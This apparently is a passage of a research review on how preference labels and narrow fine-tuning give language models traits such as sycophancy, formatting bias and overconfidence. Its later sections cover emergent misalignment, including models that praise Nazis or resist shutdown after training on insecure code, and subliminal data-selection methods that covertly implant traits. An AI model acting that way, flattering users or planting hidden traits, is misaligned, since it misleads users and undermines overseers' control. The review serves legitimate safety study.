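Developers who want a model to refuse harmful requests label their data for that purpose. Hardly anyone tells labellers to reward flattery, long answers or a confident tone, yet labellers can still choose answers with these features more often than answers without them. To show that the labels cause such a trait, researchers need evidence that the labels favour it, that a reward model trained on them learns to favour it, and that a chat model trained with that reward model shows more of it. One team has tested all three steps experimentally for formatting. Researchers still disagree about how much sycophancy comes from preference data.

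### Sycophancy in human labels

The best-known case against human labels is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. They first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake 98% of the time when a user questioned its correct answers.

The team then looked for a cause in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the answers in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, and a regression predicted the labels from these comparisons. It was right on 71.3% of held-out labels, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win. With the other features held equal, no single feature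 changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, which means a label balance of at most about 56%. Under the idealised formula given earlier, even a balance of 56% would raise a habit's frequency from 20% of answers to 74% at $\beta = 0.1$.

The team collected 266 common misconceptions and compared answers that agreed with the user against answers that corrected the user. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. The 95% figure therefore probably reflects low scores for bare corrections more than high scores for agreement. The agreeing answers were also unusually persuasive, because the team had picked each one from 4,096 attempts.

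Crowdworkers without internet access mostly preferred the explained corrections too, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They judged replies to someone else's mistake, so this test can't show whether people reward agreement with their own views.

The effects on finished answers were mixed. When Sharma's team used the Claude 2 reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers adopted users' wrong suggestions less often than unselected ones. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, its feedback on arguments became more biased towards what the user liked, and it more often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Shapira and colleagues explain how this kind of training can increase or decrease agreement with users, depending on which answers score highest. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning, which Sharma's team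 took as a sign that pretraining and SFT also contribute.

### How much comes from earlier training

Sharma's tests mostly concern checkable claims. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, extended the idea to personal advice, where a model can flatter people by protecting their self-image. Across eight models, 76% of answers offered emotional validation, compared with 22% of those written by people. The models also accepted the user's framing of the problem in 90% of answers, compared with 60% for people. The team found that existing preference datasets also reward social sycophancy.

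Preference labels can reward sycophancy without being its main source. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage of Olmo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B, another model with public training data. It used one test each for factual answers, opinions and personal advice. In all nine combinations of model and test, the sycophancy score after SFT was at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by 4.2 points on average.

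On the opinion test, a model with no lean towards the user would score 50%. Tülu 3 scored 84.8% after SFT and 92.0% after DPO, so measured from 50%, the SFT version had 83% of the later lean. The 92% figure, which is the ratio of the two raw scores, therefore slightly understates the importance of preference training. But preference training was not the largest influence on opinions even in Olmo 3, where the biggest jump, 11.7 points, came in the final stage of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

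Yang and colleagues also scored the training data. They took the average difference in a model's internal activations between agreeing and disagreeing answers, and measured how far each training example pointed in that direction. Chosen answers scored higher than rejected ones for all three models, which supports the view that labels favour sycophancy. However, preference data scored clearly higher than SFT data for only one model, and the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples. These counts are weaker evidence than the tests of each stage, because in Geng and colleagues' headings experiment a small contrast between answers had a much larger effect than imitation.

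Human labels may also have influenced the SFT data indirectly, because leading chat models that had been through preference training wrote a good part of it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not trace this influence.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Blank and colleagues, who found that DPO nearly tripled how often Olmo 3 gave in to objections. In Yang and colleagues' factual test, Olmo 3 abandoned correct answers 60.5% of the time before DPO and 63.8% after. That test used rebuttals at four levels of strength, the strongest with a citation, and such strong pressure may hide a difference that a milder objection would reveal. Blank and colleagues also removed up to 60,000 training examples that an automatic method had linked to sycophancy. This had little effect on sycophancy, although the same method worked for other behaviours. The cause is therefore more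 likely a slight difference across many pairs than a batch of obviously flattering answers.

Part of the dispute comes from treating deference to a claim in the prompt and giving in to a user's objection as the same behaviour. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions. Pretrained models already deferred to claims in the prompt, and a professor's claim moved them more than an unreliable stranger's. But they mostly kept a correct answer when the user objected without giving a reason or an alternative. Post-trained models gave in to such objections more often than the pretrained models they came from, even when the team compared answers held with equal certainty. In Tülu 3 this tendency was strongest after SFT, and DPO reduced it, while in OLMo 2 it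 grew at every stage.

Preference labels seem to favour sycophancy, but their effect on the finished model varies with how the model is trained. In some models, SFT alone produces most of the sycophancy.

### Length and formatting

Longer answers tend to win comparisons, as several early studies cited in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports that chosen answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160 in LMArena's human votes, compared with 325 and 239 in a large set of AlpacaEval comparisons judged by GPT-4. The gap was smaller in UltraFeedback, at 198 to 175, perhaps because GPT-4 scored qualities such as truthfulness separately before anyone compared the answers. These averages don't show that answers were chosen because they were longer.

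Formatting is easier to isolate. The team took answers containing a pattern such as bold text, removed the pattern, and had various models compare the two versions. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with emojis 86.75% of the time. FsfairX, the reward model that Djuhera and colleagues used to filter preference data, preferred bold text 95.5% of the time, so filtering with it could easily tilt a dataset towards bold text.

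The team then traced how this bias passes from the labels to the reward model. They took a set of UltraFeedback pairs, removed every pair containing lists or bold text, added a few pairs in which the formatted version was the chosen answer, and trained a reward model based on Llama 3 8B. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the formatted version of an answer.

| Share of biased pairs added | Prefers bold text | Prefers lists |
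|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not tested | 79.5% |

At 0.70%, the team had added no more than about 500 pairs. Label balance helps explain the result. With all other lists removed, these pairs were the reward model's only direct evidence about lists, and the response with the list won in 100% of them. The same 500 pairs would have far less effect in an ordinary dataset. If 14,000 pairs already differed in their use of lists, and lists won in 55% of them, adding 500 wins for lists would raise the balance only to 56.6%. The experiment shows that a reward model can acquire a strong bias toward a rare feature when nothing in the data opposes it.

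Finally, the team used these reward models to label a chat model's own answers and trained it on them with DPO at $\beta = 0.1$. The model then used more lists and bold text, by an amount that depended on the reward model's bias. Training with the reward model that had no added pairs also increased formatting somewhat, so the added pairs were not the only cause. Methods that keep generating and scoring new answers during training, including PPO, amplified these habits more than DPO on a fixed set did. One round of such training on 20,000 prompts produced about as much formatting as ordinary DPO on 60,000.

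Removing the formatting bias by dropping every pair with a list or bold text discarded 57% of the dataset and made the reward model less accurate. Training a reward model with separate scores for quality and formatting worked better. It cut the model's preference for bold text from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with almost no loss of accuracy.

### Where reward models and people part ways

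*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* extends this kind of test to five features (length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness) and compares models' preferences with people's. GPT-4o rewrote about 100 answers per feature to exaggerate it, then rewrote them again without it, so that both versions in each pair were its rewrites. Three people judged each pair by majority vote. For each feature, the paper reports skew, how often a model prefers the exaggerated version, and miscalibration, how often its preference differs from the human majority's.

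Miscalibration averaged 39.4%, though some disagreement is unavoidable when people are divided, as with the labels Revel and colleagues examined. Skew can overstate how strongly a reward model favors a feature, because it counts any lead in score, however small. In a sample of the four reward models' training data, answers with jargon won 54.4% of the pairs that differed in jargon. A reward model that learned exactly this balance would score the jargon version only 0.18 points higher if nothing else differed, but it would prefer that version every time.

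The results for jargon and vagueness are harder to dismiss, because reward models disagreed with the human majority on these more than half the time, which is worse than guessing. In the training data, answers with more jargon were preferred slightly more often than not, yet people disliked jargon when the rest of the answer stayed the same. Most likely, jargon had appeared alongside something people did like, such as expertise, and the reward models learned to reward the jargon.

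People preferred the flattering version about half the time, and the reward models slightly less often. Three large chat models acting as judges, including GPT-4o, preferred it about 75% to 85% of the time. If this holds for ordinary answers, replacing human labellers with such judges would add a preference for flattery that people don't share. GPT-4o was the main judge for the Tülu 3 preference data.

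The paper's remedy is to add counterfactual pairs, in which only the rejected answer has the unwanted feature. Where neither answer in a training pair had the feature, GPT-4o rewrote the rejected answer to include it, and the chosen answer stayed the same. Training on these pairs reduced average miscalibration from 39.4% to 32.5%, with the largest improvements for vagueness (22.8 points) and jargon (17.1 points). Scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

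The remedy increased miscalibration for two features, from 12.6% to 17.3% for list structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models had already scored lists about as favorably as people did and flattery slightly less favorably, so the new pairs reduced preferences that were not too strong. A developer would have to measure human preferences first to know which features need correcting. The researchers did not train a chat model with the corrected reward models, so the effect on a chat model's answers is unknown.

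### Confident wording

Preference labels tilt only slightly against hedging. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, counted expressions of certainty and uncertainty in four preference datasets, including HH-RLHF. Hedges such as "I'm not sure, maybe" appeared in 4.47% of chosen answers and 5.02% of rejected ones. If hedges occur independently in the two answers, this is a label balance of about 47%. Expressions of certainty such as "I'm 100% certain" were also slightly more common in rejected answers, so labellers favoured plain statements over both hedged and emphatic ones.

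A reward model trained on these datasets gave plain statements an average of 4.03 points, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the plain statement would beat the hedge more than 99% of the time, far more often than a 47% balance suggests. But the researchers scored only opening phrases, such as "I think it's", in reply to questions about capital cities. The reward model had not trained on anything like these fragments, and hedging about a capital city may deserve a lower score than hedging about a diagnosis.

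The evidence on finished models is observational, since the versions compared differed in more than their labels. When prompted to express their confidence, the pretrained and SFT versions of GPT-3 hedged more than they expressed certainty, while the RLHF version expressed certainty more than it hedged. Llama 2 showed the same reversal between its pretrained and chat versions. Across nine chat models, 47% of the answers that expressed certainty were wrong.

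*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports a related bias in reward models used for PPO, which favoured answers with a high stated confidence score whatever their quality. Two methods reduced the resulting overconfidence. One adds confidence scores to the reward model's training data so that it learns to match them to quality, and the other adjusts the reward during PPO according to how it compares with a running average of past rewards. Chat performance stayed similar to that of ordinary PPO.

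A model can also assign overconfident probabilities to its answers without using confident words. Yao and colleagues found that post-training multiplied the log-odds gap between a model's preferred answer and the runner-up by about 2 to 20, while accuracy on most tests changed by only a few points. In the released models, the typical probability of the preferred answer was between 0.89 and 1.0, well above their accuracy. The gap grew during both SFT and DPO, so preference labels can't be the only cause.

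This extra firmness can make a model look less sycophantic than it is. Suppose a correct answer leads a wrong one by 1 unit of log-odds, and a user's suggestion of the wrong answer reduces that lead by 2, so the model switches. If post-training raises the lead to 5 and the suggestion now reduces it by 3, the model keeps its answer, even though the suggestion affected it more than before. The same firmness also makes the model more likely to keep a wrong answer when the user is right.

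### One dataset, five measures of trust

These studies each track one feature, but every preference dataset affects many traits at once. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained three Pythia models and Llama 7B on about 100,000 HH-RLHF pairs, first with SFT on the chosen answers and then with either PPO or DPO. They then ran five tests on the models, and the average results are below.

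| Test | Result after training | Stage mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising wrong actions | Failures fell from 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO and 40.3% with DPO | Both |
| Agreeing with stereotypes | Rose from under 40% to over 80% | SFT |
| Choosing true answers over common falsehoods | Accuracy fell by 25% | SFT |
| Revealing private information | Rose by 12% | PPO or DPO |
| Toxic text | No clear change | Small opposite effects |

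SFT and preference training can move a model's toxicity in opposite directions, even on the same data. A toxicity detector flagged 5.7% of the chosen answers and 8.6% of the rejected ones. Toxicity rose slightly after SFT, which trained the model to imitate the chosen answers, including the toxic ones. It fell again after PPO or DPO, because toxic answers were more common among the rejected ones.

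A tendency to say "yes" more often could explain much of the pattern in the other results, where one trait appears to improve and three appear to get worse. In the ethics test, every action was wrong and the model had to say whether it was, so "yes" was always the right answer. It was always the wrong answer in the stereotype test, where the model had to say whether it agreed with a biased statement. Saying "yes" more often would therefore raise a model's score on the first test and lower it on the second. Li and colleagues suspect that sycophancy explains the stereotype result, and they attribute the privacy result to a greater readiness to comply with the latest request. Adding harmless actions to the ethics test would show whether the models had become better at recognising wrong ones.

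### Taste and error

Some of these preferences are reasonable. A reader may want headings in a long set of instructions, or some warmth after describing a bereavement. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that research on sycophancy does not measure how people perceive the answers and has trouble separating sycophancy from related concepts. Cheng and colleagues' comparison with human advice is open to this objection. Models offer emotional validation far more often than people do, but that alone doesn't show they offer too much, and Cheng's team does not treat the human answers as correct.

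One way to separate taste from error is to change only the feature in question and ask people which version they prefer. By this test, the reward models' preference for list structure reflects taste, since people liked it about as much, but their preference for jargon is an error. People also sometimes prefer a persuasive falsehood, as Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers did, so answers that are factually right or wrong have to be checked against the facts.

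Another way is to check whether a preference benefits the people who hold it. Zhou and colleagues had participants play a trivia game with an AI agent. Players could rely on the agent's answer, gaining a point if it was right and losing one if it was wrong, or look the answer up for no points. In a preliminary test, participants relied on plain and emphatic statements about 90% of the time, and on hedged ones only about 10%. When the agent's wording matched its accuracy, players made the right choice in 97% of rounds. When it gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds, they made the right choice in 76% of those 20 rounds and in only 86% of later ones, even though its wording matched its accuracy again by then. Each version had only about 25 players, so the exact figures are uncertain, but these players clearly lost points by preferring confident wording. Labellers who prefer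 a confident wrong answer are making a mistake if they would have picked the hedged one had they known the confident one was wrong.

Zhang and colleagues point out that a model can earn reward more easily by adding formatting than by improving what it writes, so training may exaggerate people's real preference for formatting.

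## How narrow data produces broad traits

A developer could have roughly predicted most of the traits described so far by counting compliments, lists and refusals in the training data. Counting fails when a model acquires a trait that none of its training examples show. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad answer makes a model behave badly on subjects the data doesn't cover.

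### Insecure code and its controls

Betley and colleagues found this effect by accident and reported it in 2025. Their data consisted of 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security vulnerability, according to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study that reproduced the result. The users never asked for insecure code, and the answers never warned them about it (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). After SFT, GPT-4o sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with programming.

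Researchers have since varied the data to find out which part of it matters.

| Training data | Misbehaviour on unrelated prompts |
|---|---|
| Insecure code that the user did not request | Yes |
| Secure code for the same requests | No |
| Insecure code that the user requests for teaching | Not by default |
| Wrong advice on health, law, car repair and other subjects | Yes, more than with code |
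| Correct advice on the same subjects | No |

The teaching version is the most informative control. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained on it write insecure code about as often as models trained on the original data, so the habit of writing vulnerable code doesn't by itself explain the broad misbehaviour. The difference is what the answer implies about its writer, since it is helpful to give a teacher a flawed program on request but not to slip one to an unsuspecting user.

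The contrast between secure and insecure code appears in more than one model. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared training on each in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models, and alignment scores fell in all four after training on insecure code.

Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the wrong advice in the table, in both obviously and subtly wrong versions. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Training answers don't have to be wrong to produce misaligned models. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026)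 uses a dataset of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, that has the same effect.

Betley's group later found stranger effects of the same kind, which they call weird generalisation. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites an example in which training on outdated bird names made a model answer as if it were living in the 19th century. A count of features in that dataset would find many related to birds but none related to the date. But old names are evidence of when a text was written, and the model generalised from that evidence to other subjects.

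### What happens when ordinary data dilutes the bad examples

In real training, bad examples would usually be a small part of a larger mixture. Dubiński and colleagues tested two such mixtures. One contained only recipes, and the fish recipes included a poisonous ingredient while the others were normal. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard test questions. When the researchers gave the same questions a maritime setting, it gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip and 4.3% of the time to one who wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. Neither question was about cooking, so the trait was still broader than the data, but it now appeared only when the prompt contained a related cue, such as the sea.

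The other mixture combined insecure code with helpful chat answers. Even with 90% insecure code, GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1's less than 2.1%. The researchers then added a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, telling the model to answer inside a Python template. Under this prompt, the rates were 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1 with 20% insecure code, and 25.0% and 43.3% with 90%. Even 5% insecure code produced some misaligned answers.

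The models had learned a different habit for each part of the mixture, as can happen with pooled preference datasets. A developer who tested them only with ordinary questions would have concluded that dilution had worked.

The same caution applies to repairs. Wang and colleagues found that training on 200 harmless examples after the insecure code removed the misbehaviour completely. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 harmless examples and could still bring the misbehaviour back with code-related cues. The two results are probably compatible, because Wang's test questions contained no such cues.

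### Signals that no single example shows

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a model picks up a trait from data that, unlike the insecure code, would look normal even to a careful reader. A teacher model instructed to love owls writes sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers becomes more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. Number sequences rarely carry a trait from one family of models to another. Stanford's *Subliminal Effects* (2026), a set of seminar slides, quotes a case in which sequences from GPT-4.1 nano affected another copy of that model but not Qwen2.5.

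Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, produced similar effects with ordinary preference pairs, without writing any new answers or changing any labels. Their method, logit-linear selection, keeps the pairs whose existing labels lean slightly toward a chosen trait. A system prompt describes the trait, for example by telling the model to answer everything in Spanish. A teacher model then gives each pair the score

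$$w = \log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x, \text{prompt})}{\pi(y_c \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x, \text{prompt})}{\pi(y_r \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the teacher's probability for an answer with or without the system prompt. Suppose the Spanish instruction takes the log-probability of a chosen English answer from −80 to −100, and that of the rejected English answer from −83 to −104. Both answers become far less likely, but the chosen one loses 20 and the rejected one 21, so the pair scores +1. The method adjusts the scores for length and keeps the highest.

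This score has the same form as the gap between shifts, $s(y_c) - s(y_r)$, in the DPO loss, except that the shifts come from the system prompt instead of training. A model that behaved as if told to answer in Spanish would therefore have a low loss on the selected pairs, so training that lowers the loss pushes the model towards behaving that way.

Shetty (2026), one of the researchers, describes the experiment in a lecture, *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*. The teacher was OLMo 2 7B and the data was Tulu 2.5, an older preference mixture than Tülu 3. The team removed pairs directly related to the trait, which for Spanish meant keeping only English text, and trained on the top-scoring 10%. The resulting model answered general-knowledge questions in Spanish. The chosen and rejected responses never differed in language, so judging by label counts, the labels shouldn't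 have been able to teach the model to answer in Spanish.

The method also works for other traits. The team described a love of a particular animal and removed every pair that mentioned the animal. One trained model still mentioned an elephant in its advice on household budgeting. A system prompt about a despotic ruler produced a model that proposed harsh punishment and rewriting public narratives when asked how it would handle challenges to its authority.

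Unlike number sequences, the selected pairs also affect models from other families. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) used the small OLMo 2 1B model to pick 25,000 of 740,000 Tulu 2.5 pairs, about 3%, for sycophancy, and another 25,000 for misalignment. After DPO on each set, OLMo 2 1B and four other models, including a Llama and a Qwen model, showed more of the intended trait than they had before training, and more than models trained on random pairs. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports similar transfer through normal-looking text, which passed on positive sentiment towards subjects including New York City and Stalin.

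### Why slight leanings add up

Aden-Ali and colleagues explain this with a simplified picture of a language model. They represent each system prompt as one list of numbers and each prompt with its answer as another. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives roughly the answer's log-probability. About 10,000 numbers per list capture most of the structure. In this picture, a trait is a direction, and each training pair moves the model in its own direction. Most pairs have nothing to do with Spanish, but most still move the model slightly toward or away from it.

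Suppose each selected pair gives the model a nudge of length 1, with a component of only 0.02 towards the trait and the rest in a random direction. After 100 pairs, the components towards the trait add up to 2 and the random parts to about 10, so the trait is too small to stand out. After 25,000 pairs, the trait total is 500 and the random total is about 158, because the first grows in proportion to the number of pairs and the second only to its square root. In real preference data, most pairs also favour clear and relevant answers, so the rest of each nudge isn't random and the model learns that preference too.

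A version of this claim has been proved. If the picture holds approximately and the teacher resembles the model being trained, DPO on the selected pairs changes the model's relative preferences between answers in a way that correlates with the system prompt's effect. The theorem guarantees only a correlation, which may be well short of the full behaviour.

All of these datasets came from a deliberate search. In the complete Tulu 2.5 data, leanings towards and away from Spanish probably mostly cancel out. Leanings may also accumulate without anyone selecting for them. Blank and colleagues' experiment provides some evidence of this, since removing suspect pairs hardly reduced Olmo 3's sycophancy.

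### A biased judge

Preference labels increasingly come from models. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge's bias could reach a student through the labels. A neutral copy of Qwen2.5 7B wrote five number sequences for each prompt. A second copy, told to love cats, lions or pandas, was the judge. The researchers computed how much more likely the judge was to produce each sequence under that instruction than under a neutral one. The sequence with the largest increase became the chosen answer, and the one with the smallest became the rejected answer. They trained the student on these pairs and another copy of it on the same pairs with the labels swapped.

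When cats were the favourite, DPO raised the student's preference for cats by 5.47 points relative to a control and lowered it by 7.87 points when the labels were swapped, a total difference of 13.34 points. The difference was 1.22 points with SFT on only the chosen or only the rejected sequences, although the SFT runs used at most 10,000 examples and the DPO runs used up to 30,000. The effect was weakest for pandas. A second round, in which the trained student wrote new sequences for the judge, strengthened the preference in some cases.

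The researchers describe the labels as carrying one bit per comparison. Picking a best and a worst out of five answers can convey more, up to $\log_2 20 = 4.3$ bits per prompt. But the two DPO models trained on the same pairs, so only the labels can account for the 13.34-point difference between them.

For each prompt, the researchers' rule picked the pair with the highest logit-linear selection score $w$, before any adjustment for length, so the experiment is close to a special case of that method. The judge never read two answers and stated a preference, as an ordinary model judge would. Student and judge also came from the same model, which makes subliminal transfer more likely. The researchers only did a preliminary test of judges that give their verdicts in words. It remains unclear how much a judge such as GPT-4o passes on in this way, beyond its visible preference for length and formatting.

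### Recovering a hidden signal as text

If selected pairs push a model towards acting on a hidden instruction, researchers should be able to search for that instruction. Hu and colleagues do this with a method called SALVE. They freeze the model, put adjustable numbers where its system prompt would go, and tune those numbers until the training loss on the dataset is low. Then they ask the model to repeat its system prompt and build up the instruction sentence by sentence, keeping the candidates that lower the loss most.

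The first test used number sequences from teacher models with a strong preference for a particular animal. The recovered text named the animal in 18 of 20 runs. An earlier method that also has the model put tuned numbers into words named it in 17, and seven other prompt-search methods never did.

Hu and colleagues recovered one prompt from preference pairs selected for misalignment that contained an instruction to imagine being a malevolent AI. Another, recovered from sycophancy pairs, contained a promise to give only compliments, followed by an unrelated warning about carbohydrates. For almost every student model, at least one of three attempts produced a prompt from which another model could usually identify the trait. Prompts recovered from randomly chosen pairs almost never made this possible. The study tested only datasets built to carry a trait, and a single prompt can describe only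 a dataset's strongest effects. The method might therefore miss a weak, unplanned signal in a large mixture.

SALVE also recovered the animal from number sequences that barely changed two Llama 3 student models under standard training. The same kind of data did change both models when the researchers added 16 arbitrary tokens to the student's system prompt or trained only the part of the network that represents individual tokens. A dataset that is harmless under one training method can therefore be harmful under another.

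### 6,575 datasets with surprising side effects

Until recently, researchers knew of only a few dozen datasets like these. Ye and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit research lab Transluce, automated the search for more. They looked for datasets that meet three criteria:

- **Elicitation.** Training on the dataset makes the model show a target behaviour more often than before.
- **Naturalness.** The dataset reads like ordinary post-training data, which another model judges by comparing datasets in pairs.
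- **Surprisingness.** Leading models that read the dataset fail to predict the behaviour.

The eight target behaviours include resisting shutdown, threatening the user, acting distressed and answering as if in the 19th century. In the first stage, the team generated candidate datasets of about 150 examples each and tested them on Qwen3 1.7B. One technique repeatedly rewrote descriptions of datasets and kept the most successful. Another used reinforcement learning to train a model that rewrote the answers in real instruction data. Two more came from research on subliminal learning, including a version of logit-linear selection for single answers. In the second stage, different, stronger judges scored the candidates again, because a search can produce candidates that exploit the judge used to score them. Of 9,119 candidates, 6,575 still produced their target behaviour.

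One of these datasets consists of everyday questions with unremarkable answers, yet the model trained on it apologises repeatedly when criticised. Logit-linear selection contributed only four datasets, which is consistent with the view of Aden-Ali and colleagues that example answers vary less than preference pairs and so give the method less variation to select from. When the team trained five other models on every dataset, 72% of the datasets increased the target behaviour in all five. The rate was 84% for datasets whose effect all the model auditors had predicted and 53% for datasets whose effect none had predicted.

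The team then asked 25 machine-learning researchers to read some of the datasets and pick the resulting behaviour from the list of eight. The team excluded four who failed an attention check. The rest were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for random guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model, was right in 86%.

Most of the datasets produced several of the eight behaviours, and any of them counted as correct, so chance is as high as 50% and the scores are hard to interpret. About 67% of the datasets increased resistance to shutdown, perhaps because almost any fine-tuning made the model less likely to answer questions about shutdown with a disclaimer. Someone who gave that answer every time would have been right slightly more often than the researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol named the intended behaviour in 57% of trials, and most of its other correct answers were resistance to shutdown. The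 researchers named the intended behaviour in 21% of trials, where chance is 12.5%. By either measure, GPT-5.6 Sol did much better than the researchers, who did only slightly better than chance.

### Personas, nudges and ordinary learning

One explanation for these effects is that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, and narrow data selects among them. Suppose a model starts with 99.9% of its weight on a helpful character and 0.1% on a malicious one, and that the malicious one is 50 times as likely to write insecure code nobody requested. After two such examples, the malicious character would have 71% of the weight. If a teacher had asked for the code, both characters would supply it, so the weights would not change. Real training is not this kind of calculation and needs far more examples, but the explanation predicts the difference between the two insecure-code datasets.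 It also predicts that traits found together in human writing, such as the use of old bird names and old-fashioned opinions, will appear together in the model.

Wang and colleagues offer the most direct evidence that narrow training strengthens a character the model already has. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found a feature inside GPT-4o that represents a toxic character and was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misbehaviour in the trained models. Other researchers use similar directions, called persona vectors, to screen training data. Wang and colleagues also caused misalignment in o3-mini through reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. A reward contains much less information than a written answer, so the model probably already had the character and training only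 strengthened it. The trained model sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning.

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, compared training on wrong advice with training on answers from a model told to be evil. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, wrong advice produced almost no misalignment, and the evil answers produced much more. The evil answers also left scores on a general-knowledge test nearly unchanged, while wrong advice lowered them, so misalignment isn't simply a loss of knowledge. But because the evil answers displayed the trait openly, they are weaker evidence about why data that doesn't display a trait can produce it.

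The account based on many small nudges does not treat characters as special. It predicts that a model can pick up almost any behaviour a system prompt can describe, including using a particular language, from data that never mentions it, and that the effect grows with the amount of data that leans toward the behaviour. Deleting a few suspicious examples should do little. The account's advantage is that researchers can score each training pair before training. It fits the persona account quite well, since "you are an evil AI" is a system prompt, and a model told to write as a Victorian would presumably be more likely to use old bird names.

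Li and colleagues argue that ordinary learning alone explains the effect, with a model's behaviour changing most on prompts similar to its training data. They took 822 prompts from LMArena's conversations and measured each one's distance from the training prompts in the original model's internal activations. After training, a judge model scored the answers for evilness. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, distance and evilness had an average correlation of −0.73, so prompts less like the training data tended to get less evil answers. Before training, the correlation was only −0.07. The format of the data also mattered. Rewriting advice as code, or insecure code as advice, without changing its content reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

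They also report evidence against a single evil persona. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the internal directions associated with misalignment from training on bad medical advice and bad financial advice were similar (0.77, where 1 is identical), but those from bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing its own direction lowered the rate to 1.3%. Wang and colleagues found their shared feature in versions of GPT-4o using a different technique, so differences in the models or methods may explain the conflict.

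Distance matters less than the correlation suggests. For three of the four datasets, prompts closer to the training data were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for an evil answer. The correlation also held for insecure code, where open-endedness doesn't explain it. Li and colleagues add that models prompted to act evil show no such trend. Their average correlation was −0.08, but individual models ranged from −0.66 for Olmo to +0.69 for Gemma.

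The cue experiments probably help most in choosing between these accounts. *Inoculation Prompting* reports that a model trained on insecure code requested by a teacher gives misaligned answers a small fraction of the time when given a system prompt about teaching a cybersecurity class. The same prompt has no such effect on the original model. If the teacher's request had simply made the code innocent, the model should have learned nothing malicious from it. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn conditional personas, which appear in contexts that resemble the data. This idea uses the persona account to explain why the misbehaviour is so varied and the ordinary-learning account to explain where it appears.

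### How fragile the effects are

Emergent misalignment varies widely between models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's score on a deception test rose by 23.1 percentage points after training on insecure code, and cites earlier work that found no misalignment in Qwen3 32B after training on the same kind of data. Models that started out better aligned tended to deteriorate more, though they may just be more sensitive to fine-tuning in general. The length of training also matters. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that misalignment mostly increases as the training loss falls, regardless of the learning schedule.

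Even trivial changes to a test question can change a model's score. Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of eight standard questions, in 200 variations, and averaged 30 answers to each. Depending on the model, the evilness score varied by 52 to 74 points out of 100 between versions of the same question. A test that uses one wording can therefore miss the problem or exaggerate it.

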